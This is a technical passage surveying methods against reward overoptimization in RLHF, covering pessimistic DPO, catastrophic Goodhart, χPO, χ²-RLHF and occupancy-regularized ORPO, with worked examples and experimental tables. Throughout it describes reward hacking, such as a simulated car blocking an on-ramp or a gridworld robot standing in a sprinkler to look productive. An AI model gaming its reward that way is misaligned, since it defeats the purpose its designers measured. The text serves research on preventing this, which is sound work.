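max over π, min over r of { η · (E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + L(r) }.

Here L(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss, which stops the adversary from choosing a reward function that fits the data badly. The objective combines a KL penalty with explicit pessimism, and the guarantee comes from the pessimism. Solving the problem directly is impractical for a language model, so Liu and colleagues swap the order, choosing the reward function first and then the best policy for it. The formula for π* solves the inner problem, which leaves the DPO loss plus the SFT loss.

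Swapping the order can change the answer. Consider the four responses again with β = 0.1 and neither rare response in the data. In the original order, the adversary answers a policy that favours the bad response with the reward function that gives it zero, and does the same for the good response. The best policy then gives the safe response 97% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.497. In the swapped order, the two reward functions tie and the adversary may settle on the wrong one before the policy is chosen. The best policy for that reward function is the one that gives the bad response 60% of the time. (These figures are again calculations.)

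The swap is harmless if the set of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Averaging the two candidates here gives the safe, good and bad responses a reward of 0.5 each. If the set contained that average, the swapped problem would select it and return the same 97% policy as the original. Liu and colleagues explicitly assume a slightly weaker condition and note that linear reward models and the class of Lipschitz continuous functions (those whose slope stays within a limit) satisfy it. Huang and colleagues reply that this assumption is unrealistic for language models, because the functions that a neural network can represent do not generally form a convex set.

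Both papers are right about the mathematics, but neither shows how badly real reward models violate the condition. A set of only two functions is about as far from convex as possible. A large network can probably represent something close to the average of two reward functions it can represent, which would make the swap less harmful. Liu and colleagues report that their method beat DPO in two training setups based on the Zephyr chat models, and that preferred responses lost much less probability during training. So the SFT loss may well be useful in practice, even though nobody has shown that the assumption behind its guarantee holds for language models.

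### Heavy-tailed errors

In the examples so far, no score is wrong by more than one point. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider errors with no upper limit and find a different kind of failure. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how often very large errors occur under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0, and light-tailed otherwise.

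Suppose the probability that a response's proxy reward exceeds t under the reference policy is t⁻³. Raising the total probability of responses that score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 in 100 increases the average proxy reward by more than 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of responses that score above a million to 1 in 100,000 instead also increases the average by more than 10, but at a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The chi-squared divergence is larger for the second change, about 10⁸ compared with 10⁵. If the tail were exponential, with a probability of e^(−t), each of these changes would have a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

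Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed distribution of proxy reward with a finite mean, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small KL divergence barely changes its average, so the proxy reward can grow without limit with almost no gain in true reward. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. It is a practical consequence of the infinite exponential moment that makes the KL bound useless for heavy-tailed errors.

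The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both grow, which could still improve the true reward. A bounded reward prevents the failure. A model with a limited context length can produce only finitely many texts, so its rewards are technically bounded, but the bound may be too high to help in practice.

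They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked light-tailed on text from a chat model but were ambiguous on random tokens. A search for token sequences that this model would wrongly score highly found none that would help a policy much. Producing the best sequence it found 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

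If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the KL-optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. The weight exp((true reward + error)/β) splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error. Because the two are independent, the error factor doesn't change how strongly the policy favours high true reward. If they are also normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward.

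The four-response example shows why light tails are not enough. Its errors are bounded, and therefore light-tailed, but they depend on the true reward: the fitted reward is too high for a response worth 0 and too low for one worth 1. Kwa and colleagues give a case in which the error averages zero at every level of true reward, but only mediocre responses have any error. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses, so selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings no improvement.

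They suspect that this kind of dependence also explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall during training, given that the open reward models looked light-tailed. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a stronger search might find heavy tails in the open models.

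## Chi-squared penalties in offline preference training

A chi-squared penalty grows linearly with a response's density ratio, whereas a KL penalty grows with the ratio's logarithm. If a response goes from ten times to ten thousand times as likely as under the reference policy, the KL penalty rises from 2.3β to 9.2β, while a chi-squared penalty of β times the ratio rises from 10β to 10,000β.

Huang and colleagues build the heavier chi-squared penalty into DPO by changing one function in its loss, and call the result χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO). The method is offline, so it learns from a fixed set of comparisons. They prove that the policy it learns performs nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

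### From the penalty to a link function

Suppose developers have a reward model r̂ and maximise

E[r̂(x,y)] − (β/2) · χ²(π ‖ π_ref).

The factor of one half matches the definition of χ² that Huang and colleagues use, and it keeps the later formulas simple. Writing w for the density ratio, the best policy has

w = max(0, (r̂(x,y) − k(x))/β),

where k(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. If no response ends up at zero, this simplifies to w = 1 + (r̂ − r̄)/β, where r̄ is the mean score under the reference policy. An extra point of score then adds 1/β to the density ratio, whereas under a KL penalty it multiplies the ratio by e^(1/β). At β = 0.1 the comparison is between adding 10 and multiplying by about 22,000.

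The simplified formula is negative for any response that scores more than β below the mean. The best policy assigns such a response a probability of exactly zero, even if the reference policy produces it often.

These zeros are a problem for DPO, which infers the reward from the policy. When the density ratio w is positive, r̂ = βw + k, so the policy determines the score up to k, a constant for the prompt. When the ratio is zero, we know only that the score is at or below k. A mediocre response and a terrible one may both have zero probability, so one can no longer write the Bradley-Terry loss for that pair in terms of the policy alone.

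Huang and colleagues repair this by keeping the KL penalty and adding the chi-squared penalty to it:

E[r̂(x,y)] − (β/2) · χ²(π ‖ π_ref) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The slope of the KL term becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, so the best policy never removes a response entirely. For every response that the reference policy can give, the optimum satisfies

r̂(x,y) = β · φ(w) + (a constant for each prompt), with φ(z) = z + log z.

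The link function φ converts a density ratio into a reward. DPO's link function is log z. Under the mixed penalty, the logarithm dominates when the density ratio w is small, so the policy makes low-scoring responses exponentially unlikely, much as it would under a KL penalty. When w is large, the linear term dominates, and the ratio grows roughly in proportion to the score. The KL term is needed only to make the conversion possible. Huang and colleagues show that multiplying this term by any positive fraction preserves the same guarantee.

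The link function also limits how far the policy can go. Suppose scores lie between 0 and R_max. Density ratios average one under the reference policy, so some response has a ratio of at most one, and φ of that ratio is at most one. No other response scores more than R_max higher, so its φ is at most 1 + R_max/β. Since φ(w) is at least w whenever w is at least one, every density ratio satisfies

w ≤ 1 + R_max/β.

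With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the chi-squared penalty limits a response to 11 times its reference probability. A response with a reference probability of one in a million can therefore reach at most 0.0011%, whatever its reward-model score. Under a KL penalty with the same β, it could reach 2%.

### The χPO loss

Putting the new link function into the DPO loss gives the χPO loss, which is the average over pairs of

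−log σ( clip[ β φ(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β φ(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] ).

The clip keeps the difference between −2R_max and 2R_max. Everything else is the same as in DPO, including the data and the absence of a separate reward model.

With the new link, the policy can fit the same preference while staying much closer to the reference policy. Suppose β is 0.1, fitting the data requires one response's implicit reward to be one point higher than another's, and the lower-reward response stays at its reference probability. Under DPO, the better response must become 22,000 times as likely as under the reference policy. Under χPO, it only has to become 8.8 times as likely, because φ(8.8) is about 11 and φ(1) is 1.

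The clip may matter more for long responses than the formula suggests. If each token in a 200-token response becomes 5% likelier, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times likelier. At β = 0.05, DPO's implicit reward for that response is about 0.5, while χPO's is about 850. If R_max is 1, the clip cuts the difference in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses to 2, and the pair stops influencing training. If the rejected response's probability has not changed, the clip takes effect once the preferred response's tokens are on average only about 1.8% likelier than under the reference policy. A pair that the policy misorders by more than 2R_max also has no gradient to correct it.

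### What the theorem promises

The theorem compares the learned policy with a comparator policy and defines the shortfall as the comparator's mean true reward minus the learned policy's. It assumes that both responses in every comparison come from the reference policy, that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that true rewards lie between 0 and R_max. It also assumes that the candidate policies include the optimum of the mixed objective for the true reward. This means the implicit reward model must be able to express the true reward, which it cannot do in the misspecified case that Ackermann and colleagues study. Finally, it assumes that the implicit rewards of any two responses to a prompt differ by at most V_max under every candidate policy.

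Let n be the number of comparisons, N the number of candidate policies and C the comparator's coverage coefficient. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constant factors, the shortfall is at most

√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β, where ε² = V_max² · e^(4R_max) · log(N/δ) / n.

The bound holds for every comparator at once. If β suits a particular comparator, the last two terms are no larger than the first, and the shortfall scales as √(C/n). This doesn't depend on the coverage of other policies, so the data can be uninformative about other policies the learner might have chosen. For the reference policy, C = 1, so a suitable β also keeps the learned policy from being much worse than the model that training started from.

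### How the proof works

The first step treats χPO as an ordinary reward-model fit. Its implicit reward is r̂ = βφ(w), and the mean squared error in reward differences under the reference policy is at most about ε².

By the transfer inequality, the error in any policy's estimated improvement is at most √(coverage coefficient · ε²). This is not a problem for the comparator, because its coverage coefficient C is small by assumption. But the learned policy's coverage coefficient, Ĉ, could be huge, because nothing so far constrains it.

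The penalty prevents this, although χPO never computes it. Huang and colleagues prove that the learned policy exactly maximises the mixed objective for its own implicit reward, r̂. The slope of the objective with respect to the probability of a response is r̂ − βφ(w), apart from a constant, and the definition of r̂ makes this zero for every response. Because the objective is concave, a policy at which every slope is zero is the maximiser. The comparator therefore cannot score higher on this objective than the learned policy.

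The shortfall is therefore at most the amount by which the objective undervalues the comparator plus the amount by which it overvalues the learned policy, both relative to the reference policy.

The objective undervalues the comparator by at most √C · ε of reward error plus the comparator's penalty. Since KL never exceeds χ², that penalty is at most (3/2) · β · (C − 1). Huang and colleagues call this effect bias, meaning that the objective scores a good policy lower for differing from the reference.

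For the learned policy, the penalty works in the opposite direction. The objective can overvalue it by at most

√Ĉ · ε − (β/2) · (Ĉ − 1).

The possible error grows with the square root of Ĉ, while the penalty grows linearly with Ĉ, so the penalty eventually exceeds the error. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.02, a policy with Ĉ = 25 might be overrated by 0.5, and its chi-squared penalty of 0.24 offsets all but 0.26 of that. At Ĉ = 400, the possible error is 2, but the penalty is nearly 4. The overoptimization term is the worst case over all values of Ĉ, ε²/(2β) + β/2, which does not depend on the learned policy.

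Adding everything up, and ignoring the complications that clipping brings, the shortfall is at most

√C · ε + (3/2) · β · C + ε²/(2β).

A KL penalty fails because it grows more slowly than the possible error. A policy with Ĉ = 400 has a KL divergence of at most log 400, or about 6 nats, so at β = 0.02 its penalty is at most 0.12, while the error can reach 2.

The assumption about V_max forces every candidate policy to have density ratios of order V_max/β or less, so the data already cover, to that extent, every policy the learner could choose. One might object that this assumes too much, but Huang and colleagues answer that the bound comes from the mixed penalty, since any set of bounded reward functions produces policies that satisfy it with V_max at most 2R_max. They add that the bound alone gives a weaker result. Substituting Ĉ ≈ V_max/β into the transfer inequality, without using the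 penalty again, gives a shortfall that shrinks as n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2). The same crude argument for a KL penalty, where ratios can reach e^(R_max/β), gives a rate of only 1/log n. The n^(−1/2) rate therefore depends on both the bound on the ratios and the cancellation in the proof.

### Chi-squared RLHF with a separate reward model

Developers who prefer a separate reward model can apply the penalty directly. Huang and colleagues call this version χ²-RLHF. It fits r̂ as usual and then uses PPO or a similar algorithm to maximise the mean of

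r̂(x,y) − β · w/(1 + ηw),

where η is a small smoothing parameter. With η = 0 the charge is β times the density ratio, which corresponds to a penalty of β · χ². A positive η stops the charge on any response from exceeding β/η. The theorem allows η up to β/(8R_max), so the ceiling is never lower than 8R_max, and a response with an enormous density ratio still costs far more than any reward it could bring.

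Smoothing removes V_max from the guarantee and leaves its three terms otherwise unchanged. It should also help in practice, because an average over a few samples is very noisy when one of them may have a density ratio of 17,000. However, the bound gains two terms, one for optimisation error and one that shrinks as more unlabelled prompts are used in training. The second is easy to keep small because prompts cost little to collect compared with human preferences.

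### The exponential factor and the choice of β

The theorem's bound on the shortfall has a factor of e^(2R_max), so the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy has a factor of e^(4R_max). That factor is about 55 when rewards range over one point and about 485 million when they range over five.

Huang and colleagues regard the exponential as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) agree that it affects every known method that learns from rankings alone, but show that it disappears if the data also include sufficiently accurate ratings of how much better the preferred response is. Ratings help because they directly measure large gaps, whose size is hard to infer from comparisons. Their method uses a KL penalty, though they mention that a chi-squared version could be derived the same way.

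The size of the exponent is less settled. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee with a factor of only e^(R_max/2) for a rival method, PEPO, in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. But their bound also grows with the number of prompts and the number of possible responses, so it is no more usable as a numerical guarantee for language models.

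Choosing β is a more practical problem. The proof's last two terms balance at β = ε/√(3C), but nobody knows ε for a neural network, and C depends on the comparator the developer hopes to match. The best comparator has the best combination of high true reward and good coverage, so finding it would require knowing the true reward. Huang and colleagues say in a footnote that it is unclear how to choose the ideal β from the data.

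A developer can instead set β in proportion to ε and ignore C, but the bound then grows with C instead of √C. Against a comparator with C = 100, the guarantee is ten times weaker, and restoring it takes a hundred times as many comparisons. Barla and colleagues count this against χPO, because PEPO gets the √C dependence without knowing C. In practice, developers can try several values of β and have people or a judge model rate the results. This is sensible, but it uses fresh feedback on new policies, which offline training is supposed to avoid.

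### The four responses again

The example with a safe, a good, a bad and a filler response shows roughly how much changing the penalty achieves. As before, the 100 comparisons include neither rare response, and the fit has swapped the rewards of the good and bad ones. The table shows the optimum of the mixed objective for this wrong reward, calculated from the formula, not from experiments.

| β | Probability of safe | Probability of bad | Proxy reward | True reward | True reward, KL only |
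|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.007 | 0.287 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.009 | 0.320 | 0.314 | 0.362 |
| 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.015 | 0.395 | 0.382 | 0.418 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.029 | 0.496 | 0.467 | 0.201 |
| 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.038 | 0.517 | 0.478 | 0.037 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.525 | 0.474 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.240 | 0.620 | 0.380 | 0.000 |

At β = 0.1 the policy gives the bad response about 3% of the time, compared with 60% under the KL penalty, and earns a true reward of about 0.47. The fitted reward is as wrong as before, but the error has little effect on the policy because the bad response is rare under the reference policy and its density ratio reaches only 5.7.

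The probability of the safe response, which the data do cover, rises from 0.50 to 0.93. Under the KL penalty, it falls to 0.40. Huang and colleagues cite this contrast as evidence that a pessimistic penalty can stop DPO from lowering the probability of preferred responses.

Overoptimization still occurs with the chi-squared penalty. As β decreases down the table, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the true reward peaks and then falls slowly. The best β, about 0.07, leaves a shortfall of about 0.02 against always giving the safe response, compared with 0.08 for the best KL penalty. Any β between about 0.015 and 0.16 beats the best KL penalty. The mixed policy drops below the reference policy only when β is about 0.005, compared with 0.11 for KL.

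At the largest values of β, the KL policy earns more reward than the mixed-objective policy. The mixed objective adds to the full KL penalty, so at the same β it constrains the policy more and limits how far the policy can shift even toward the safe response. Comparing the two methods at equal β therefore slightly favors KL when the penalty is too strong and the mixed objective when it is too weak.

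A developer cannot see the true reward column, so a fairer test might choose β by a rule that depends only on the number of comparisons, n. With β = 1/√n, the mixed policy's shortfall is 0.033 for 100 comparisons and 0.0012 for 10,000. With the KL penalty, the same rule makes the shortfall rise from 0.30 to 0.50, because the policy moves almost all its probability to the bad response as β shrinks.

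The mixed penalty also works on the two-prompt problem, where no β works well under KL. At the best β, its shortfall is about 0.024 with 100 comparisons and 0.0013 with 10,000, compared with 0.057 and 0.013 for KL.

### The summarisation experiment

Huang and colleagues tested χPO against DPO on TL;DR, a Reddit summarisation dataset. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned copy of Pythia-1b, an open language model with about a billion parameters, and used the same learning rate and other shared settings. GPT-4o judged whether the resulting summaries beat those of a baseline. The table gives the win rate at the end of training, with standard errors over three random seeds.

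| β | Epochs | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

Huang and colleagues describe a penalty coefficient of β = 0.05 and one epoch (one pass through the training data) as a standard setup for DPO. In that setup, χPO and DPO perform equally well. With β = 0.005 and four epochs, χPO still wins about half its comparisons, while DPO wins almost none.

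They also measured the win rate every 250 steps over two epochs of training. DPO's win rate peaked after about half an epoch and then declined, while χPO's kept improving until it levelled off in the second epoch. At the same β, χPO's KL divergence from the reference policy was much lower than DPO's.

The experiment supports the claim that χPO tolerates a badly chosen β and excessive training much better than DPO does. It doesn't show that χPO produces a better model than well-tuned DPO, since their best results differ by less than one standard error. Some of χPO's advantage at β = 0.005 must come from its heavier penalty. Close to the reference policy, half of χ² is about equal to the KL divergence, so χPO's penalty is about twice DPO's at the same β, and the gap widens farther from the reference. Plotting true quality against KL divergence, or tuning β separately for each method over a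 wide range, would separate the effect of the penalty's shape from the effect of its strength.

χPO also lost ground at β = 0.05, where four epochs cost it more than eight percentage points. And although the paper describes χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, the two values in its table differ by a factor of ten. Huang and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary, which seems right for one small model on one task.

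### Variants and an independent test

Other researchers have since built on the idea. *SquareχPO* (2025) adapts χPO to training that must be robust and satisfy differential privacy, a formal limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any one example. The version of χPO it starts from keeps the link function z + log z. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study policies that must guarantee one group a minimum reward while serving another. Their main analysis uses a KL penalty, and they extend it to a family of divergences that includes chi-squared. Both papers are theoretical and do not settle whether the chi-squared penalty helps in ordinary training.

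Barla and colleagues offer a more direct test on larger models, though they invented PEPO and so have a stake in the outcome. PEPO splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a DPO-like policy on each. When it generates text, it favours responses that have a reasonable probability under all of these policies. An overrated response that is likely under only one of them therefore gets little weight.

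The training data came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which several language models answered each prompt and GPT-4 scored the answers. Each trained model was then evaluated by how often it beat the model it started from on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions.

| Starting model | PEPO (%) | χPO (%) | DPO with an SFT loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
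| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

χPO clearly improved both models. It was level with DPO plus an SFT loss on Llama and ten points ahead on Mistral, but PEPO beat it on both. Each figure comes from the method's best epoch, so the comparison leaves out any decline later in training, which is where χPO had its largest advantage on TL;DR.

The test also falls outside the conditions of χPO's theorem, because the responses in UltraFeedback came from a mixture of other models, including GPT-4, and not from the reference policy. χPO's penalty therefore measures distance from the wrong distribution. Barla and colleagues think this explains PEPO's lead. They illustrate the problem with a prompt that has three possible responses, whose mean rewards are 1, 1.5 and 1. The data come from a policy that gives the middle response 93% of the time. If that policy is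 also the reference policy, χPO and PEPO both beat DPO. But if the reference policy gives the last response 99.95% of the time and each of the others 0.025%, χPO fails even though the data cover the best response well.

The failure would remain even if χPO were given the exact mean rewards. At the β of 0.001 that Barla and colleagues use, always giving the best response would gain half a point of reward but incur a chi-squared penalty of about two points. The link function implies that the optimal χPO policy gives the best response only about 12% of the time. A KL penalty of the same weight would be less than 0.01 points, so with exact rewards it would allow the policy to give the best response every time. This mismatch is deliberately extreme, and the UltraFeedback results suggest that χPO can work under a milder one. Still, a chi-squared penalty discourages responses that are rare under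 the reference policy, on the assumption that the data say little about them. When the data come from another source, the penalty can keep the policy from giving the responses whose rewards are best known.

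## Chi-squared penalties on visited states in reinforcement learning

χPO treats a whole response as one action and learns its rewards from human comparisons. In much of reinforcement learning, a policy instead takes a long series of actions that affect what it encounters next, and the designers may write the reward by hand. Laidlaw and colleagues derive a chi-squared penalty for this wider setting. It applies to the states that a policy visits as well as to the actions it takes there.

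### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

In one of their examples, a few autonomous cars share a highway and its on-ramp with simulated human drivers. The true reward is minus the average commute time, and the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. In ordinary driving, commutes are shorter when speeds are higher. But a policy trained hard on average speed stops a car on the ramp indefinitely. Highway traffic then moves freely and the average speed rises, while the cars behind the stopped one never arrive.

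A proxy reward counts as reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. If that correlation is r, the proxy is called r-correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. By this definition, a policy that still earns more than the reference policy is not hacking, even if it gains far less than it could and its true reward has started to fall.

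A learned reward can also qualify. Its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.9 if its mean squared error under the reference policy is at most a tenth of the true reward's variance. This bound doesn't directly apply to rewards learned from comparisons, because the Bradley-Terry loss determines rewards only up to an additive constant for each prompt, and these constants can weaken the correlation across prompts.

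The occupancy measure describes how often a policy visits each state s and takes each action a there:

μ_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) · E_π[ Σ_t γ^t · 1{s_t = s and a_t = a} ].

The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) gives later steps less weight. The factor (1 − γ) makes the values sum to one, so the occupancy measure is a probability distribution. A policy's mean reward is the mean of R(s,a) under this distribution. Density ratios and the chi-squared divergence then work as before, with occupancies in place of response probabilities.

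### A lower bound on the true gain

Measure each gain from the reference policy's mean reward, in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. The main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues (their Theorem 5.1) states that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)),

provided that the new policy never visits a state-action pair that the reference policy never visits.

The proof subtracts r times the rescaled true reward from the rescaled proxy. Under the reference policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². By the Cauchy-Schwarz argument used earlier for reward error, the remainder's mean under the new policy is at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). This mean equals the proxy gain minus r times the true gain, so rearranging gives the theorem.

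Suppose r is 0.8 and a policy raises the proxy reward by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the same proxy gain does not guarantee an improvement.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy, which gives a sharper bound:

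true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

This raises the guarantee in the first case from 0.5 to 0.8 but leaves it negative in the second, at −0.24. The two bounds always have the same sign, and both are positive exactly when the proxy gain exceeds √(1 − r²) · √χ². No policy can have a proxy gain above √χ², so before either bound guarantees an improvement, a policy must achieve more than 60% of the largest proxy gain possible for its χ² at r = 0.8, and more than 92% at r = 0.4.

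### Gains that the bound cannot certify

The theorem can guarantee an improvement, but in some problems it does so for no policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1, there is a problem where some policy would improve both rewards, yet the bound is zero or negative for every policy it covers. Their construction for r = 0.5 has two situations.

| Situation and action | Frequency under the reference policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
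|---|---|---|---|
| First situation, action A | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| First situation, action B | 1/3 | −1 | 0 |
| Second situation, either action | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |

Always choosing A raises the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations and the proxy by 0.41. The χ² is 2/3, so the bound is −0.60. A partial shift towards A does not help, because the proxy gain and √χ² shrink in the same proportion. The policy cannot control which situation arises, and that accounts for three quarters of the proxy's variance.

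The bound still suggests a cautious objective. Dropping the constants, it tells developers to maximise

E_π[proxy reward] − λ · √χ², with λ = σ · √(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. A less accurate proxy calls for a heavier penalty. The reference policy itself has a bound of zero, so the policy with the highest bound cannot have a lower true reward than the reference policy. This holds only if developers know r, can measure χ² accurately and actually find the best policy. The penalty also discourages good behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows.

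### Small changes in action, large changes in state

RLHF usually penalises the divergence between two policies' action probabilities in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues use a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes to show why this can fail. The policy sets the insulin dose, the true reward measures the patient's health, and the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin. A policy trained on the proxy may give only slightly less insulin at each step, so its action probabilities remain close to the reference policy's. But the small reductions add up, and the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. The occupancy measure includes glucose levels, so a penalty on it reflects this change.

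They also prove a result for penalties based on any f-divergence between action distributions, such as KL or chi-squared, with any increasing function applied to the average over time. For each such penalty and each r between 0 and 1, there is an environment with an r-correlated proxy where some policy improves the penalised objective but earns less true reward than the reference policy.

Their environment has a good state and a bad state, and the policy can move from the good state to the bad one, where it then stays. The true reward is 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, and the proxy reverses these values. In all other states, the two rewards agree and the policy has no influence. Suppose γ is 0.99, r is 0.8, and the reference policy leaves the good state with probability 1% per step. A new policy that leaves with probability 2% lowers the mean true reward by 0.033 and raises the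 mean proxy reward by the same amount. The KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions in the good state is only 0.004 nats.

If γ is 0.999 and the two probabilities are 0.1% and 0.2%, the KL divergence falls about tenfold, but the loss of true reward remains 0.033. Any fixed penalty on the average action divergence therefore becomes too weak as γ approaches 1 and the probabilities shrink in this way. At γ = 0.99, the occupancy penalty is 0.063, which exceeds the proxy gain of 0.033.

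The environment in the theorem depends on the penalty, so a heavier penalty could still work in any one environment. The failure also depends on the averaging. The discounted *sum* of the KL divergences over time steps is never smaller than the KL divergence between occupancy measures, because a full history gives at least as much information about which policy produced it as one state and action do. In the example, this sum stays near 0.013 nats as γ approaches one. A KL penalty summed over a whole episode therefore avoids this failure, though it still has KL's weakness on rare, badly overrated outcomes.

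### From single-turn chat to agents

In single-turn chat, the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. Prompts come from a dataset that the policy cannot influence, so their probabilities cancel in the density ratio. Penalizing occupancies is therefore the same as penalizing responses, for both chi-squared and KL.

One can also treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in this setting the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the discounted sum of token-level KL divergences. Chi-squared divergence has no such equality, because density ratios multiply across tokens.

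Whether to penalise actions or states matters again for an agent that uses tools or holds a long conversation. Its actions affect the tool outputs and user messages it receives later, so a small change in behaviour may lead to very different situations, as in the insulin example. The paper recommends occupancy penalties for such agents, but its experiments with language models involve only single responses.

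### The ORPO algorithm

Nobody can compute the occupancy measure exactly in a complex environment. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2023) introduced Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), an algorithm that estimates the ratio, and tested it on a gridworld and a driving task. Each iteration of the later chi-squared version has five steps.

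1. Run both the current policy and the reference policy, and record the states and actions that each one visits.
2. Train a discriminator, which is a neural network that classifies state-action pairs by which policy produced them. With ideal training, its output d(s,a) is the logarithm of the density ratio.
3. Estimate χ² as the mean of e^d − 1 over the current policy's state-action pairs.
4. Replace each proxy reward with R̃(s,a) − (λ/√χ²) · (e^(d(s,a)) − 1).
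5. Update the policy on these adjusted rewards with PPO.

If χ² is 1, a state-action pair that is ten times as common under the new policy as under the reference costs 9λ.

Exponentiating the output of a neural network can produce enormous numbers. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore drop the top and bottom 1% of values when they estimate χ², and limit how much the penalty can change any one reward. Without this limit, numerical errors stopped training, but making it ten times larger or smaller changed the results little. In one environment, the limit was only 1.25 times the proxy's standard deviation. The theorem doesn't cover a penalty clipped this tightly, because its guarantee depends on the penalty increasing as the ratio grows.

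### Results in five environments

The experiments used the traffic and glucose simulators, a pandemic simulator, a gridworld and RLHF. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits the political backlash they cause. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. For RLHF, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion served as the true reward.

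The table shows the median true reward over five random seeds, with the standard deviation. Higher is better, and each penalty uses its best coefficient.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 ± 3.53 | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −599.0 ± 1.6 | 9.16 ± 0.80 | 2.35 ± 0.14 |
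| KL, actions | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | 16.81 ± 0.27 | 6.33 ± 0.11 |
| χ², actions | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 6.24 ± 0.09 |
| KL, states | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −58.4 ± 3.4 | – | 7.07 ± 0.11 |
| χ², states | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −54.7 ± 1.0 | – | 9.07 ± 0.06 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | – | 6.86 ± 0.17 |
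| χ², states and actions | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | – | 9.17 ± 0.11 |

Without a penalty, the policy did far worse than the reference policy in every environment. Penalising occupancies helped most in the glucose environment, where the action penalties gave no improvement over the reference policy. Most of that benefit came from including states, since switching from KL to chi-squared added little. Chi-squared made a large difference in the gridworld, but KL on states alone gave the best median in the pandemic simulator.

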